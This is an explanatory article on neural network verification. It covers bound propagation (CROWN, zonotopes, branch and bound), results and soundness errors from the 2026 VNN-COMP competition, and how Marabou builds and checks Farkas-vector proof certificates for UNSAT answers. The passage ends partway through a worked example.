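# Scalable abstraction and checkable certificates in neural network verification

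## What a neural network verifier answers, and why "no counterexample" needs evidence

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove, with a program, what a trained neural network can and cannot output. A verifier analyzes every input in a region at once, usually infinitely many, whereas testing runs the network on a finite sample. Researchers have built verifiers for image classifiers, for networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft, and for networks that predict power flows in electricity grids.

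Abstraction and certificates have been hard to combine in neural network verification. The verifiers that handle the largest networks rely on *abstraction*, which means they replace a network's exact behaviour with a simpler description that contains it, then analyze that description. Other verifiers produce *certificates*, files that an independent program can use to confirm that an answer is right, but these verifiers have mostly had to work without abstraction.

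### Networks, queries and answers

A feed-forward network passes numbers through a sequence of layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant, and applies an activation function to the result. The function that verification research has studied most is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

ReLU(*b*) = max(0, *b*)

A ReLU neuron is *active* when its sum *b* is positive, and it then outputs *b*. Otherwise it is *inactive* and outputs zero. The output layer has no activation function, so for a fixed set of active neurons, the whole network is one linear formula. But a region of inputs can contain many patterns of activity, up to 2ⁿ for *n* neurons.

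A *verification query* consists of a network, a set of allowed inputs and a set of forbidden outputs. The verifier has to determine whether any allowed input produces a forbidden output. The answer SAT (satisfiable) means that such an input, called a *counterexample*, exists. UNSAT (unsatisfiable) means that none exists, so the property the user wanted holds.

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) works through a query that can be settled by hand. The inputs are *x*₁, between 2 and 3, and *x*₂, between −1 and 1. One hidden neuron computes ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂), and a second multiplies that value by −2 and applies ReLU again to produce the output. The forbidden outputs lie between 0.25 and 0.5. Since *x*₁ − *x*₂ is at least 1, the first neuron always outputs at least 1. The second therefore receives at most −2 and outputs 0, which is outside the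 forbidden range, so the answer is UNSAT. If the forbidden range were 0 to 0.5, the answer would be SAT, and any allowed input, such as (2, 0), would be a counterexample.

The standard example from practice is *local robustness*: small changes to an input should not change the output much. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, call a network *f* robust around an input *x̂* if, for every *x*,

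‖*x̂* − *x*‖ ≤ ε implies ‖*f*(*x̂*) − *f*(*x*)‖ ≤ δ

where ε and δ are small constants. For an image classifier the usual version concerns the label. The allowed inputs are all images that differ from a given photograph by at most ε in each pixel value, and the forbidden outputs are those in which some wrong class scores at least as high as the right one. One set of queries in the field's annual competition, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, uses small colour photographs of 3,072 pixel values and an ε of 1/255, a single step of brightness. Even if one counts only the images that an ordinary file can store, up to 3³⁰⁷² of them lie in that region, a number with more than 1,400 digits. No test suite makes a dent in it.

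Other queries come from what the data represents. In ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark in the field, small networks advise a pilot on how to avoid another aircraft. One of its properties requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching.

A verifier is *sound* if it never answers UNSAT when a counterexample exists. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it settles every query. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound but useless. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entrant in the 2026 competition, is incomplete because it searches for a counterexample, then attempts a quick proof, and answers "unknown" if both fail. A program that checked all 2ⁿ activity patterns one by one with exact arithmetic would be sound and complete, but it would not finish on any network of practical size. Complete verifiers therefore use *case splits*,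 which divide a query in two by fixing one neuron as active in one half and inactive in the other. They try to make as few splits as possible.

### Two ways to abstract

*Bound propagation* works forward through the layers and computes, for each neuron, a range or a pair of linear bounds that contains every value the neuron can take. The hand calculation above is an example. On larger networks the bounds are wider than the true ranges, because the method discards information about how neurons depend on one another, and the excess accumulates from layer to layer. If the over-estimate of the outputs does not overlap the forbidden set, the property holds. Otherwise the property may or may not hold, and the verifier has to tighten its bounds or split the query. The top-ranked tools in the 2026 competition combine bound propagation with splitting.

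*Network reduction* shrinks the network by merging or removing neurons and adjusting the remaining weights, so that the smaller network's possible outputs include those of the original. An UNSAT answer for the smaller network therefore also holds for the original. The counterexample behind a SAT answer can be an artefact of the reduction, so the verifier must try it on the original network and, if it fails there, restore some of the removed detail.

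Both methods are safe because they can only over-estimate the range of the network's outputs. SobolBox, another competition entrant, can under-estimate it. It samples the network at many points, searches from the best of them for extreme outputs, and returns UNSAT if none of the outputs it finds is in the forbidden set. The true range may extend further, so SobolBox's developer describes its UNSAT answers as "high-confidence but unsound".

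### Why only one of the answers carries its own evidence

Anyone who doubts a SAT answer can run the network on the counterexample and check the output. This test works regardless of how the verifier found the input or whether its code has bugs. The competition's organisers run it on every counterexample they receive, using a fixed version of a standard program for executing networks.

Rounding errors complicate the check. Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that missed the constraints by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could report a counterexample to it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, the input must satisfy its constraints exactly. A counterexample whose output meets the constraints only to within 0.0001 still earns points, but the organisers no longer treat it as proof that another tool's UNSAT answer is wrong.

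An UNSAT answer is a claim about every point in a region, but unlike a counterexample, it gives the user nothing to run. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, by Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, reports that verification tools have more than 20,000 lines of code and cites several reports of soundness bugs in them. Many of the tools also call Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program. All of this belongs to the *trusted base* of a bare UNSAT answer, meaning all the code and assumptions that must be right for the answer to be right. Running a second verifier may not expose an error, because the two can share code. SuperSimple, for example, takes its bound propagation from a library written by the winning tool's developers, and a bug in that library could lead both tools to the same wrong answer.

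A certificate is a file that the verifier writes along with its UNSAT answer, and a separate program, the *checker*, accepts or rejects it. If the checker accepts, bugs in the verifier no longer matter, just as they do not matter for a counterexample. Users then have to trust only the checker and the code that reads in the query. This is a gain only if the checker is much simpler than the verifier. The checker that Isac and colleagues built mostly goes through the certificate and adds up multiples of linear constraints, and they propose to trust that code outright. Developers of Boolean satisfiability solvers, which decide whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true, adopted this approach years ago, and their annual competition requires proofs of unsatisfiability in its main track.

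The parser that reads the query may also be wrong. Cordeiro and colleagues note that the one-line robustness condition above grows to a couple of thousand lines in VNN-LIB, the field's standard query language, and that the language had no formal definition. Every tool had its own parser, and these differed slightly in what they accepted. A new version of VNN-LIB, released in 2026, comes with a formal grammar and shared parsers. A checker can still only confirm the answer to the query as written.

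### How short a certificate can be

Counterexamples are short: one number per input. Certificates for UNSAT answers cannot always be, unless a widely held belief about computation is false.

The reason is that a ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle. Take a Boolean formula made of clauses, each of which demands that at least one of three literals be true, a literal being a variable or its negation. Give the network one input between 0 and 1 for each variable *x*, and read the negation of *x* as 1 − *x*. For a clause with literals *p*, *q* and *r*, a single neuron computes

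ReLU(1 − *p* − *q* − *r*)

which is 1 if all three are false and 0 if at least one is true. Two more neurons per variable suffice to compute *x* − ReLU(2*x* − 1), which is zero at 0 and at 1 and positive everywhere between, and so exposes any input that is not a clean true or false. Now ask whether some input makes all these quantities zero. A counterexample to that query is precisely an assignment that satisfies the formula.

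A fast method for every verification query would therefore quickly solve every such formula, and so every problem in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short, easily checked evidence. Verification with ReLU networks is itself in NP, since a counterexample is such evidence. It is thus *NP-complete*, which means it is one of the hardest problems in NP. Isac and colleagues note that this holds even if the property only sets lower and upper bounds on inputs and outputs.

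UNSAT is the "no" answer, and coNP is the class of problems whose "no" answers have short evidence. If every UNSAT query had a certificate whose length and checking time grew only polynomially with the size of the query, then "no" answers to every problem in NP would have such certificates too, and NP would equal coNP. Whether they are equal is an open question, but most complexity theorists expect that they are not. If they are right, no certificate format can keep both length and checking time polynomial for every UNSAT query.

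This is a worst-case limit, and we can infer little from it about typical queries. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester contributed the SAT ReLU benchmark to the competition. It consists of 100 random formulas of up to 100 variables in an encoding of this kind, and four of the tools solved all of them.

### Wrong answers in practice

The competition penalises errors heavily. A correct answer, SAT or UNSAT, earns 10 points, a timeout or "unknown" earns none, and an incorrect answer loses 150. For most queries, the organisers do not know the right answer in advance. When tools disagree, the SAT answer is judged wrong unless its counterexample passes a check, in which case the UNSAT answers are judged wrong. An UNSAT answer that nobody refutes counts as correct.

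Ladner and colleagues list the following results as incorrect, out of 3,373 queries in the competition's main track.

| Tool | Results counted as incorrect | Where they fell |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks, 661 of them on sentence classifiers |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on sentence classifiers, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on sentence classifiers, 4 elsewhere |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
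| ACT | 10 | 7 on distorted digits, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | image generators |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

These figures combine wrong answers with missing or invalid counterexamples. Agate's developer attributes its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that writes them out, and the tool received no credit for any SAT answer. The bug was harmless because the check caught it. α,β-CROWN, the winner, received its one penalty on a query that no tool settled. An unrefuted UNSAT answer would have earned points there, so the penalty was more likely for a rejected counterexample. The published tables do not separate the two kinds of failure for the other penalties, so the number of false UNSAT answers among them is unknown.

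Errors that nobody could have caught are more worrying. On the image-generator benchmark, SobolBox received credit for nine UNSAT answers, more than any other tool, although its method cannot prove any of them. ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, answered UNSAT on all 200 robustness queries about vision transformers, a type of image classifier with a more complicated structure, and received full marks. The next best tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 123. The results don't show whether ACT's method suits these networks or some of its answers are false. The benchmark's designers had warned of this problem, because they had filtered out most queries with findable counterexamples and few remained that could expose an unsound tool.

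The α,β-CROWN team proposed SoundnessBench to address this gap. It consists of 60 synthetic queries about two small networks built from standard parts. In some of the queries, the designers planted counterexamples that are hard to find with the usual search methods, which follow the network's gradient towards a violation. A verifier with a soundness bug is liable to answer UNSAT on these queries even though a counterexample exists. In 2026, α,β-CROWN found valid counterexamples for 45 of the queries, and several tools answered UNSAT on 14. NeuralSAT's eight penalties were all for queries with a confirmed counterexample. CORA found no counterexamples for the 45 queries and gave no answer on them, as a sound tool should when it misses a counterexample.

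Planted counterexamples test the verifier, however, and a clean record on them does not show that its next answer, on a different network, is correct. This matters more now that AI writes verifiers. Over two months, a team at Stony Brook University used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to create Vibecheck, which came second in 2026. Vibecheck does not appear in the table of incorrect results, and it found 39 of the 45 counterexamples in SoundnessBench, which is good evidence of its quality. But 1,947 of its answers in the main track were UNSAT, and for each of those a user has only the tool's record as evidence, and nothing specific to the query. The organisers list more rigorous evaluation of soundness among their ideas for future competitions, and as a longer-term goal they want to require every solver to produce proofs of its UNSAT answers.

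## How bound propagation lets verifiers scale

Most of the UNSAT answers in the 2026 competition came from verifiers that bound a network's output over the whole input region at once. These bounds are cheap, and a graphics processor (GPU) can compute thousands of them in parallel. A network with two hidden neurons is enough to show how the calculation works:

*y* = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁)

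Both inputs lie between 0 and 1. Only one of the two neurons can be active at a time, so *y* is the distance between the inputs, and its true range is 0 to 1. If outputs of 1.5 or more are forbidden, the right answer is UNSAT.

### Intervals

Interval propagation gives every neuron a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u*, and works forward from the inputs. For a layer with weights *W* and constants *b*, the new limits are

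*l*′ = *W*⁺*l* + *W*⁻*u* + *b*

*u*′ = *W*⁺*u* + *W*⁻*l* + *b*

where *W*⁺ keeps only the positive weights and *W*⁻ only the negative ones. The upper limit thus combines the highest values of the neurons that push the sum up with the lowest values of those that pull it down. The verifier then applies ReLU to both limits and moves on to the next layer.

In the example, *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between −1 and 1, and so does *x*₂ − *x*₁. After the ReLU, each neuron lies between 0 and 1, which gives *y* ≤ 2. This bound is sound but too loose to exclude 1.5. An output of 2 would need *x*₁ to exceed *x*₂ by 1 and *x*₂ to exceed *x*₁ by 1 at the same time, and the intervals contain no information to rule this out.

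The looseness of interval bounds grows quickly with depth. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) splits the bound calculation between two GPUs and, to save communication, uses intervals for some hidden neurons where the standard method computes tighter bounds. On a digit classifier with four layers of 256 neurons, this loosened the lower bounds on the outputs by up to 5.6. With six layers, it loosened them by up to 792, which makes them useless for most purposes.

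### Enclosing the ReLU between lines

A tighter method keeps track of how each neuron depends on earlier ones. Weighted sums are linear already, so only the ReLU is in the way. Let *z* be the sum that enters a neuron, with *z* between *l* and *u*. If *u* is at most 0, the neuron always outputs 0, and if *l* is at least 0, it always outputs *z*. Neither case needs any approximation. A neuron with *l* negative and *u* positive is *unstable*, and the verifier encloses its output between two lines:

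*az* ≤ ReLU(*z*) ≤ *u*(*z* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*), where 0 ≤ *a* ≤ 1

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, (*l*, 0) and (*u*, *u*), and the graph lies below it in between. The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope from 0 to 1 keeps it at or below the graph. Together, the two lines form the *linear relaxation* of the neuron. The upper line is furthest above the graph at *z* = 0, where the gap is −*ul*/(*u* − *l*), so the error shrinks as the range narrows.

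Both neurons in the example have *l* = −1 and *u* = 1, so each upper line is (*z* + 1)/2. Putting in the two sums gives

*y* ≤ (*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 1)/2 + (*x*₂ − *x*₁ + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel, so the bound equals the true maximum and the verifier can answer UNSAT. Interval arithmetic doesn't get this bound because it replaces *x*₁ − *x*₂ with a lower and an upper bound before the inputs can cancel.

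In a deeper network, the verifier gets the same effect by *backward substitution*, which starts at the output and removes one layer at a time. For an upper bound the steps are:

1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer.
2. Replace each unstable neuron by one of its lines: the upper line if its weight in the sum is positive, the lower line if it is negative.
3. Replace each *z* by the weighted sum that defines it, and collect terms. The bound now refers to the layer before.
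4. Repeat until only the inputs are left, then set each input to the end of its range that makes the bound largest.

A lower bound swaps the roles of the lines. CROWN, which dates from 2018, and its close relative DeepPoly both work in this way.

The lines in step 2 depend on *l* and *u*, so the verifier needs a range for every hidden neuron before it can bound the output. According to Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, the tightest simple way to get these ranges is to treat each hidden neuron as an output and run the same procedure on the part of the network leading to it. They say one backward substitution takes about as much computation as one gradient calculation in training.

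Other verifiers propagate *zonotopes* forward through the layers. A zonotope expresses each neuron as a constant plus multiples of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. In the example, *x*₁ = (1 + *e*₁)/2 and *x*₂ = (1 + *e*₂)/2, so the two sums are (*e*₁ − *e*₂)/2 and its negative. Weighted sums are again exact, and as *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) explains, the ReLU needs a relaxation only when the neuron is unstable. A common relaxation gives each unstable neuron a new unknown *e* for the error, which here turns ReLU(*z*) into *z*/2 + 1/4 + *e*/4. When the verifier adds the two neurons, the *z* terms cancel, so *y* is between 0 and 1. PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, and CORA, which came sixth, both use zonotopes.

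### When one pass is not enough

The cancellation in the example is partly luck. A small change to the second neuron spoils it:

*y* = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1)

The true maximum is still 1, and both sums still range from −1 to 1. The upper lines now add up to *x*₁ + 1/2, which can reach 1.5. If outputs of 1.2 or more are forbidden, the bound neither rules them out nor shows that any input produces one. The verifier has to answer "unknown", so bounding alone is sound but incomplete.

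Better lines would not help, since the upper line is already the lowest one that stays above the graph. Every method that relaxes one neuron at a time runs into this limit, known as the *convex relaxation barrier*. A bound on both neurons together can get past it. Writing *z*₁ and *z*₂ for the two sums,

ReLU(*z*₁) + ReLU(*z*₂) ≤ (*z*₁ + *z*₂ + 1)/2

holds for every allowed input, and the right-hand side equals *x*₁, which is at most 1. Such *multi-neuron* bounds are expensive to find for a whole network. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, therefore computed them only for a few neurons, which they chose with the rules that verifiers normally use to pick a neuron for splitting. They added the method to Marabou, an established verifier, and tested it on robustness queries about digit classifiers. It solved 49% more queries than Marabou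 without it, with a 17% shorter running time.

The more common remedy is *branch and bound*, in which the verifier bounds the query, splits it if the bound is too loose, and repeats the process on each part. In the modified example, the verifier might first split on the neuron with input *x*₁ − *x*₂.

- If that neuron is inactive, it contributes 0. The upper line of the other neuron gives *y* ≤ (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2 ≤ 1, and this half is finished.
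- If it is active, it contributes exactly *x*₁ − *x*₂. The bound becomes (3*x*₁ − *x*₂)/2, which can still reach 1.5, so the verifier splits on the second neuron too.
  - With both neurons active, *y* = 2*x*₁ − 1 ≤ 1.
  - With only the first active, *y* = *x*₁ − *x*₂ ≤ 1.

All three remaining parts exclude 1.2, so the answer is UNSAT.

For ReLU networks, splitting restores completeness. Each split removes one unstable neuron, and once none are left, the network is a single linear formula on that part of the region. Linear programming, which optimises a linear formula under linear constraints, can then either prove that the part produces no forbidden output or find a counterexample. The number of parts is finite, so the process must end in exact arithmetic. This argument does not cover smooth functions such as the sigmoid, which have no finite set of linear pieces, although splitting still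 tightens their bounds.

Verifiers can also cut the input region into smaller boxes. This suits networks with few inputs, such as the five of ACAS Xu, better than networks that process photographs, which have thousands. Li and colleagues describe a rule for choosing which input to cut. If the current linear bound has coefficient *aᵢ* on input *i*, the verifier halves the range of the input for which |*aᵢ*| times the width of that range is largest, because that input contributes most to the spread of the bound.

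### What the CROWN family adds

The number of parts can grow exponentially, so a practical verifier needs bounds that are tight enough to keep that number down and fast enough to compute for each part that remains. α,β-CROWN, which won the competition every year from 2021 to 2024 and again in 2026, combines several techniques to produce such bounds.

*Optimised slopes* are the α in the name. CROWN picks the slope *a* of each lower line by a fixed rule. α-CROWN treats the slopes as adjustable numbers and improves them by gradient ascent, much as one trains a network. The first example shows what is at stake. With slopes *a*₁ and *a*₂ for its two neurons, the lower bound is

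*y* ≥ *a*₁(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + *a*₂(*x*₂ − *x*₁) = (*a*₁ − *a*₂)(*x*₁ − *x*₂)

whose smallest value is −|*a*₁ − *a*₂|. Slopes of 1 and 0 give a bound of −1, and equal slopes give 0, the true minimum. Every choice between 0 and 1 is sound, so the search can stop at any point without risk to the answer.

*Multipliers for split constraints* are the β. A split adds a constraint such as *x*₁ − *x*₂ ≤ 0, which cuts the input box diagonally. Ordinary backward substitution ends by setting each input to one end of its range, and it ignores the cut. Suppose the first neuron of the original example is inactive. Then *x*₂ − *x*₁ can never be negative, yet its lower bound over the whole box is still −1, so the second neuron still looks unstable. The remedy is to subtract a multiple of the quantity that the split has made non-negative:

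*x*₂ − *x*₁ ≥ (*x*₂ − *x*₁) − β(*x*₂ − *x*₁), for any β ≥ 0

With β = 1 the right-hand side is 0, so the second neuron is stable. In a real network each split neuron has its own multiplier, and the verifier uses gradient ascent to find good values for the multipliers and slopes together.

Earlier verifiers usually passed the split constraints to a linear programming solver, which had to run separately for each part. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) reports that the multipliers made branch and bound up to three orders of magnitude faster than methods based on linear programming. Much of the gain comes from GPUs, which can bound many parts at once because bounding with multipliers consists of matrix multiplications. Li and colleagues describe processing tens of thousands of input boxes simultaneously.

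*Cutting planes* are additional linear inequalities that hold for the real network but not for its relaxation. One extension, BICCOS, derives them from the search. If the verifier has shown that two neurons cannot both be active in any counterexample, it can express this as *p*₁ + *p*₂ ≤ 1, where *p* is 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one. This inequality also tightens the bounds in other parts of the search, so the verifier needs fewer splits.

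A verifier typically begins with a quick search for counterexamples, then does one round of bounding without splits. It starts branch and bound only if both are inconclusive.

### Results at competition scale

The 2026 competition shows how far this approach reaches. The main track had 24 benchmarks, each worth up to 100 points, and 3,373 queries. The nine best tools were:

| Tool | Main technique | Score | Queries solved | UNSAT answers |
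|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Linear bounds with splitting | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 |
| Vibecheck | Linear bounds and zonotopes with splitting | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 |
| PyRAT | Zonotopes with splitting | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 |
| NeuralSAT | Bounds with learning from failed branches | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 |
| NNV | Star sets | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 1,028 |
| CORA | Zonotopes with splitting | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 878 |
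| Bright | Linear bounds with splitting | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | 1,026 |
| n2v | Star sets and zonotopes | 984.5 | 1,677 | 632 |
| SuperSimple | Linear bounds without splitting | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 |

Star sets are shapes defined by linear constraints on shared unknowns. They are more precise than zonotopes but require more computation. Ladner and colleagues conclude that the best-performing tools run linear bound propagation on GPUs within a branch-and-bound framework. None of the top eight teams mentions network reduction, the other form of abstraction, when describing its tool.

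SuperSimple runs CROWN and α-CROWN but never splits, so comparing it with α,β-CROWN helps show how much splitting adds. On malware classifiers, SuperSimple proved 120 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 121, so splitting was hardly needed. On ACAS Xu, they proved 54 and 139. On the CIFAR-100 image benchmark, SuperSimple proved none and α,β-CROWN proved 127. The CIFAR-100 gap overstates the difference because the benchmark's designers had removed the queries that plain CROWN could prove. SuperSimple also ran on a machine without a GPU.

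The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of the network's properties, Vibecheck proved 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved 15 each. An ACAS Xu network, by comparison, has 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters. But size alone is a poor measure of difficulty, because some of the VGG-16 queries let only a single pixel vary, which leaves most neurons stable.

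The same tools can fail on much smaller networks. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness queries about six image classifiers, all trained to be easy to verify, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. It timed out on 2,994 queries, about 5% of the total, and the rate for one of the networks was 14%. The competition used 60 of the 60,000 queries, weighted towards the hard ones, as a benchmark, and α,β-CROWN solved 38 of them.

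### Larger networks and transformers

Bound propagation often runs out of memory before it runs out of time, because backward substitution stores a coefficient for every pair of neurons that a bound connects. Most of these coefficients are zero. In *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) observe that the pattern of zeros usually depends on the network's architecture and rarely on its weights or the input region. Their system, Scepter, works out the pattern once and generates a program for that architecture, which the user can run again for other regions and weights. They prove that, in exact arithmetic, the program computes the same bounds as the general method.

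Scepter completed DeepPoly analysis on ResNet50, with 2.94 million neurons, and on VGG-16, with 13.6 million. No other DeepPoly implementation in the comparison finished on either network, and the largest network any of them completed had about 968,000 neurons. Completing the analysis means only that the program produced bounds, which may still be too loose to prove a given property. In a separate test, Singh and colleagues used Scepter for input splitting, with 25 seconds per query. It proved 68 properties on which the same procedure timed out with auto_LiRPA, the library behind α,β-CROWN.

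α,β-CROWN handled VGG-16 in July, but its library failed on that network in Scepter's tests. The single-pixel queries in the competition probably explain part of the difference. α,β-CROWN also has more ways to save work than a plain DeepPoly run.

Transformers, the architecture behind language models, are harder to bound. Their attention layers multiply quantities that both depend on the input, and a product is not linear. Linear bounds for it do exist. If *x* is at least *lₓ* and *y* is at least *l_y*, then (*x* − *lₓ*)(*y* − *l_y*) cannot be negative, and multiplying out gives

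*xy* ≥ *l_y x* + *lₓ y* − *lₓ l_y*

Three similar inequalities complete the enclosure. But the gaps are wide when the ranges are wide, and a transformer stacks many such products, along with the softmax function, which turns scores into proportions.

The competition's vision transformers are therefore tiny, with two or three layers, three attention heads and at most 76,000 parameters. Their designers also replaced the usual layer normalisation with a simpler kind. α,β-CROWN solved 123 of the 200 queries about them.

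Researchers have begun to apply bound propagation to language models. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses CORA's zonotopes for this. It also notes that verifiers usually give up completeness to handle large networks. NeuralSAT's developers have proposed ZonoGPT, an abstract domain (a family of enclosing shapes) intended for large GPT models.

### What a run leaves behind

By the time α,β-CROWN returns UNSAT, it has computed nearly everything needed to check that answer. For each finished part of the search, it had a list of splits, a range for every neuron, the slopes and multipliers, any cutting planes, and a linear bound that excludes the forbidden outputs. Someone with these numbers could repeat the calculation without searching. For the modified two-neuron example, the whole record is two splits and three short inequalities, which anyone can check by hand.

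Verifiers normally discard this material. In the branch-and-bound procedure that Li and colleagues give, a box whose bound succeeds is not put back on the list of open boxes, and when the list is empty the procedure returns only "Verified". The user learns that every box was verified, but not what the boxes were or which bounds verified them.

Keeping the material would take a lot of memory, because a long search goes through a very large number of parts, each with its own slopes. Vorobyov and Ilyushin found that in branch and bound the slopes, rather than the network's weights, filled the GPU's memory. But a checker would not have to repeat or trust the gradient search, because any slopes between 0 and 1 and any non-negative multipliers give a valid bound once the neuron ranges are right. Certificates for linear bounds rely on this. The ranges need their own evidence, because each comes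 from an earlier round of bounding, and a single range that is too narrow can invalidate every bound that depends on it.

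## How a proof-producing verifier builds and checks a certificate

When Isac and colleagues described their method in 2022, they knew of no other neural network verifier that could back an UNSAT answer with a certificate. They built the method into Marabou, whose core is a solver for linear constraints. At each step, the solver adds multiples of some equations to others. If the verifier records the multiples, a checker can redo the addition and see whether it ends in a contradiction.

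### From a network to equations

Marabou represents each neuron by two variables, *b* for the sum that enters it and *f* for the value it outputs. Take again the query with inputs *x*₁ between 2 and 3 and *x*₂ between −1 and 1, two neurons in a row, and forbidden outputs between 0.25 and 0.5. It becomes three equations,

*b*₁ = *x*₁ − *x*₂

*b*₂ = −2*f*₁

*y* = *f*₂

together with the bounds on *x*₁, *x*₂ and *y*, and the two ReLU constraints *f*₁ = ReLU(*b*₁) and *f*₂ = ReLU(*b*₂). Since *y* equals *f*₂, a counterexample also needs *f*₂ between 0.25 and 0.5.

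The equations and bounds form a linear program, which Marabou solves with the *Simplex* algorithm. Simplex starts from values that satisfy the equations but may break the bounds. It repeatedly rewrites the equations by adding multiples of one to another and adjusts the values, until either all the bounds hold or one equation shows that some variable cannot reach its permitted range.

Simplex ignores the ReLU constraints, so it may return values the network can't produce. For example, it could return *x*₁ = 2, *x*₂ = 1, *b*₁ = 1, *f*₁ = 0, *b*₂ = 0 and *f*₂ = *y* = 0.25. These values satisfy all three equations, but *f*₁ should be 1 because *b*₁ is 1. Marabou then splits on a neuron. The active half adds *b* ≥ 0 and *f* = *b*, and the inactive half adds *b* ≤ 0 and *f* = 0. Simplex runs again on each half.

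The certificate is a *proof tree* that copies these splits. For the example, it looks like this:

- First neuron inactive (*b*₁ ≤ 0, *f*₁ = 0): contradiction, with the vector (−1, 0, 0)
- First neuron active (*b*₁ ≥ 0, *f*₁ = *b*₁): split again
  - Second neuron inactive (*b*₂ ≤ 0, *f*₂ = 0): contradiction, with the symbol *f*₂
  - Second neuron active (*b*₂ ≥ 0, *f*₂ = *b*₂): contradiction, with the vector (−2, 1, 0, −2, 0)

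The three leaves together cover every input, so if all of them are contradictory, no counterexample exists.

### The Farkas lemma

The vectors at the leaves are *Farkas vectors*. Write the constraints at a leaf as

*AV* = 0 and *l* ≤ *V* ≤ *u*

where *V* lists the *n* variables, *A* has one row for each of the *m* equations, and *l* and *u* hold the lower and upper bounds. An equation with a constant term fits this form if one replaces the constant by an extra variable whose two bounds are equal. The version of the Farkas lemma that Isac and colleagues use states that exactly one of two things is true. Either some *V* satisfies all the constraints, or there is a vector *w* of *m* multipliers for which the combined row *w*ᵀ*AV* = *c*₁*x*₁ + … + *c*ₙ*x*ₙ satisfies

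Σ *cᵢuᵢ* (over all *cᵢ* > 0) + Σ *cᵢlᵢ* (over all *cᵢ* < 0) < 0

The left-hand side is the largest value that the combined row can take within the bounds. A solution would make every row of *A* zero, and therefore any combination of the rows, so if this largest value is below zero, there is no solution. The checker relies only on this argument. The harder half of the lemma, that a suitable *w* always exists when the constraints have no solution, guarantees the verifier a certificate of just *m* numbers for every contradictory leaf.

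At the leaf where both neurons are active, there are five equations, the last two of which come from the splits.

| Row | Equation | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *x*₁ − *x*₂ − *b*₁ = 0 | −2 |
| 2 | −*b*₂ − 2*f*₁ = 0 | 1 |
| 3 | *f*₂ − *y* = 0 | 0 |
| 4 | *b*₁ − *f*₁ = 0 | −2 |
| 5 | *b*₂ − *f*₂ = 0 | 0 |

In the sum, *b*₁ and *f*₁ cancel, which leaves

−2*x*₁ + 2*x*₂ − *b*₂ = 0

The left-hand side is largest when *x*₁ is 2, *x*₂ is 1 and *b*₂ is 0, its lower bound at this leaf. That gives −4 + 2 − 0 = −2, so the equation cannot hold.

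The leaf where the first neuron is inactive needs only row 1, multiplied by −1. This gives −*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *b*₁ = 0, but the left-hand side is at most −2 + 1 + 0 = −1, so it cannot equal 0. At the remaining leaf, the split sets *f*₂ to 0 while the query requires it to be at least 0.25. No arithmetic is needed there, so the certificate only needs to record the variable whose bounds contradict each other.

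### Where the multipliers come from

Simplex rewrites its equations many times before it finds a contradiction, but the certificate has to refer to the original equations. The verifier therefore gives each original equation its own extra variable. As Simplex adds equations together, the coefficients of these variables show what multiple of each original equation the result contains, so the verifier can read off the multipliers with almost no extra computation.

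Marabou also tightens the bounds on its variables by interval propagation, often many thousands of times in a run. Storing a separate proof of each tightening would fill the memory, mostly with steps that never contribute to a contradiction.

Isac and colleagues instead keep two vectors for each variable, one for its current upper bound and one for its current lower bound. Each vector shows how to derive that bound directly from the *ground bounds*, those that come with the query or from a split. All vectors start at zero. Suppose the verifier uses the equation *xᵢ* = Σ *cⱼxⱼ* to lower the upper bound of *xᵢ*. It then sets

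*U*(*xᵢ*) = Σ *cⱼU*(*xⱼ*) (over all *cⱼ* > 0) + Σ *cⱼL*(*xⱼ*) (over all *cⱼ* < 0) + *r*

where *U* and *L* are the vectors for upper and lower bounds, and *r* expresses the equation itself in terms of the original rows. The rule for lower bounds is the mirror image. At the leaf with both neurons active, it produces the Farkas vector in three steps:

1. Row 1 gives *b*₁ ≥ 2 − 1 = 1, with the vector (1, 0, 0, 0, 0).
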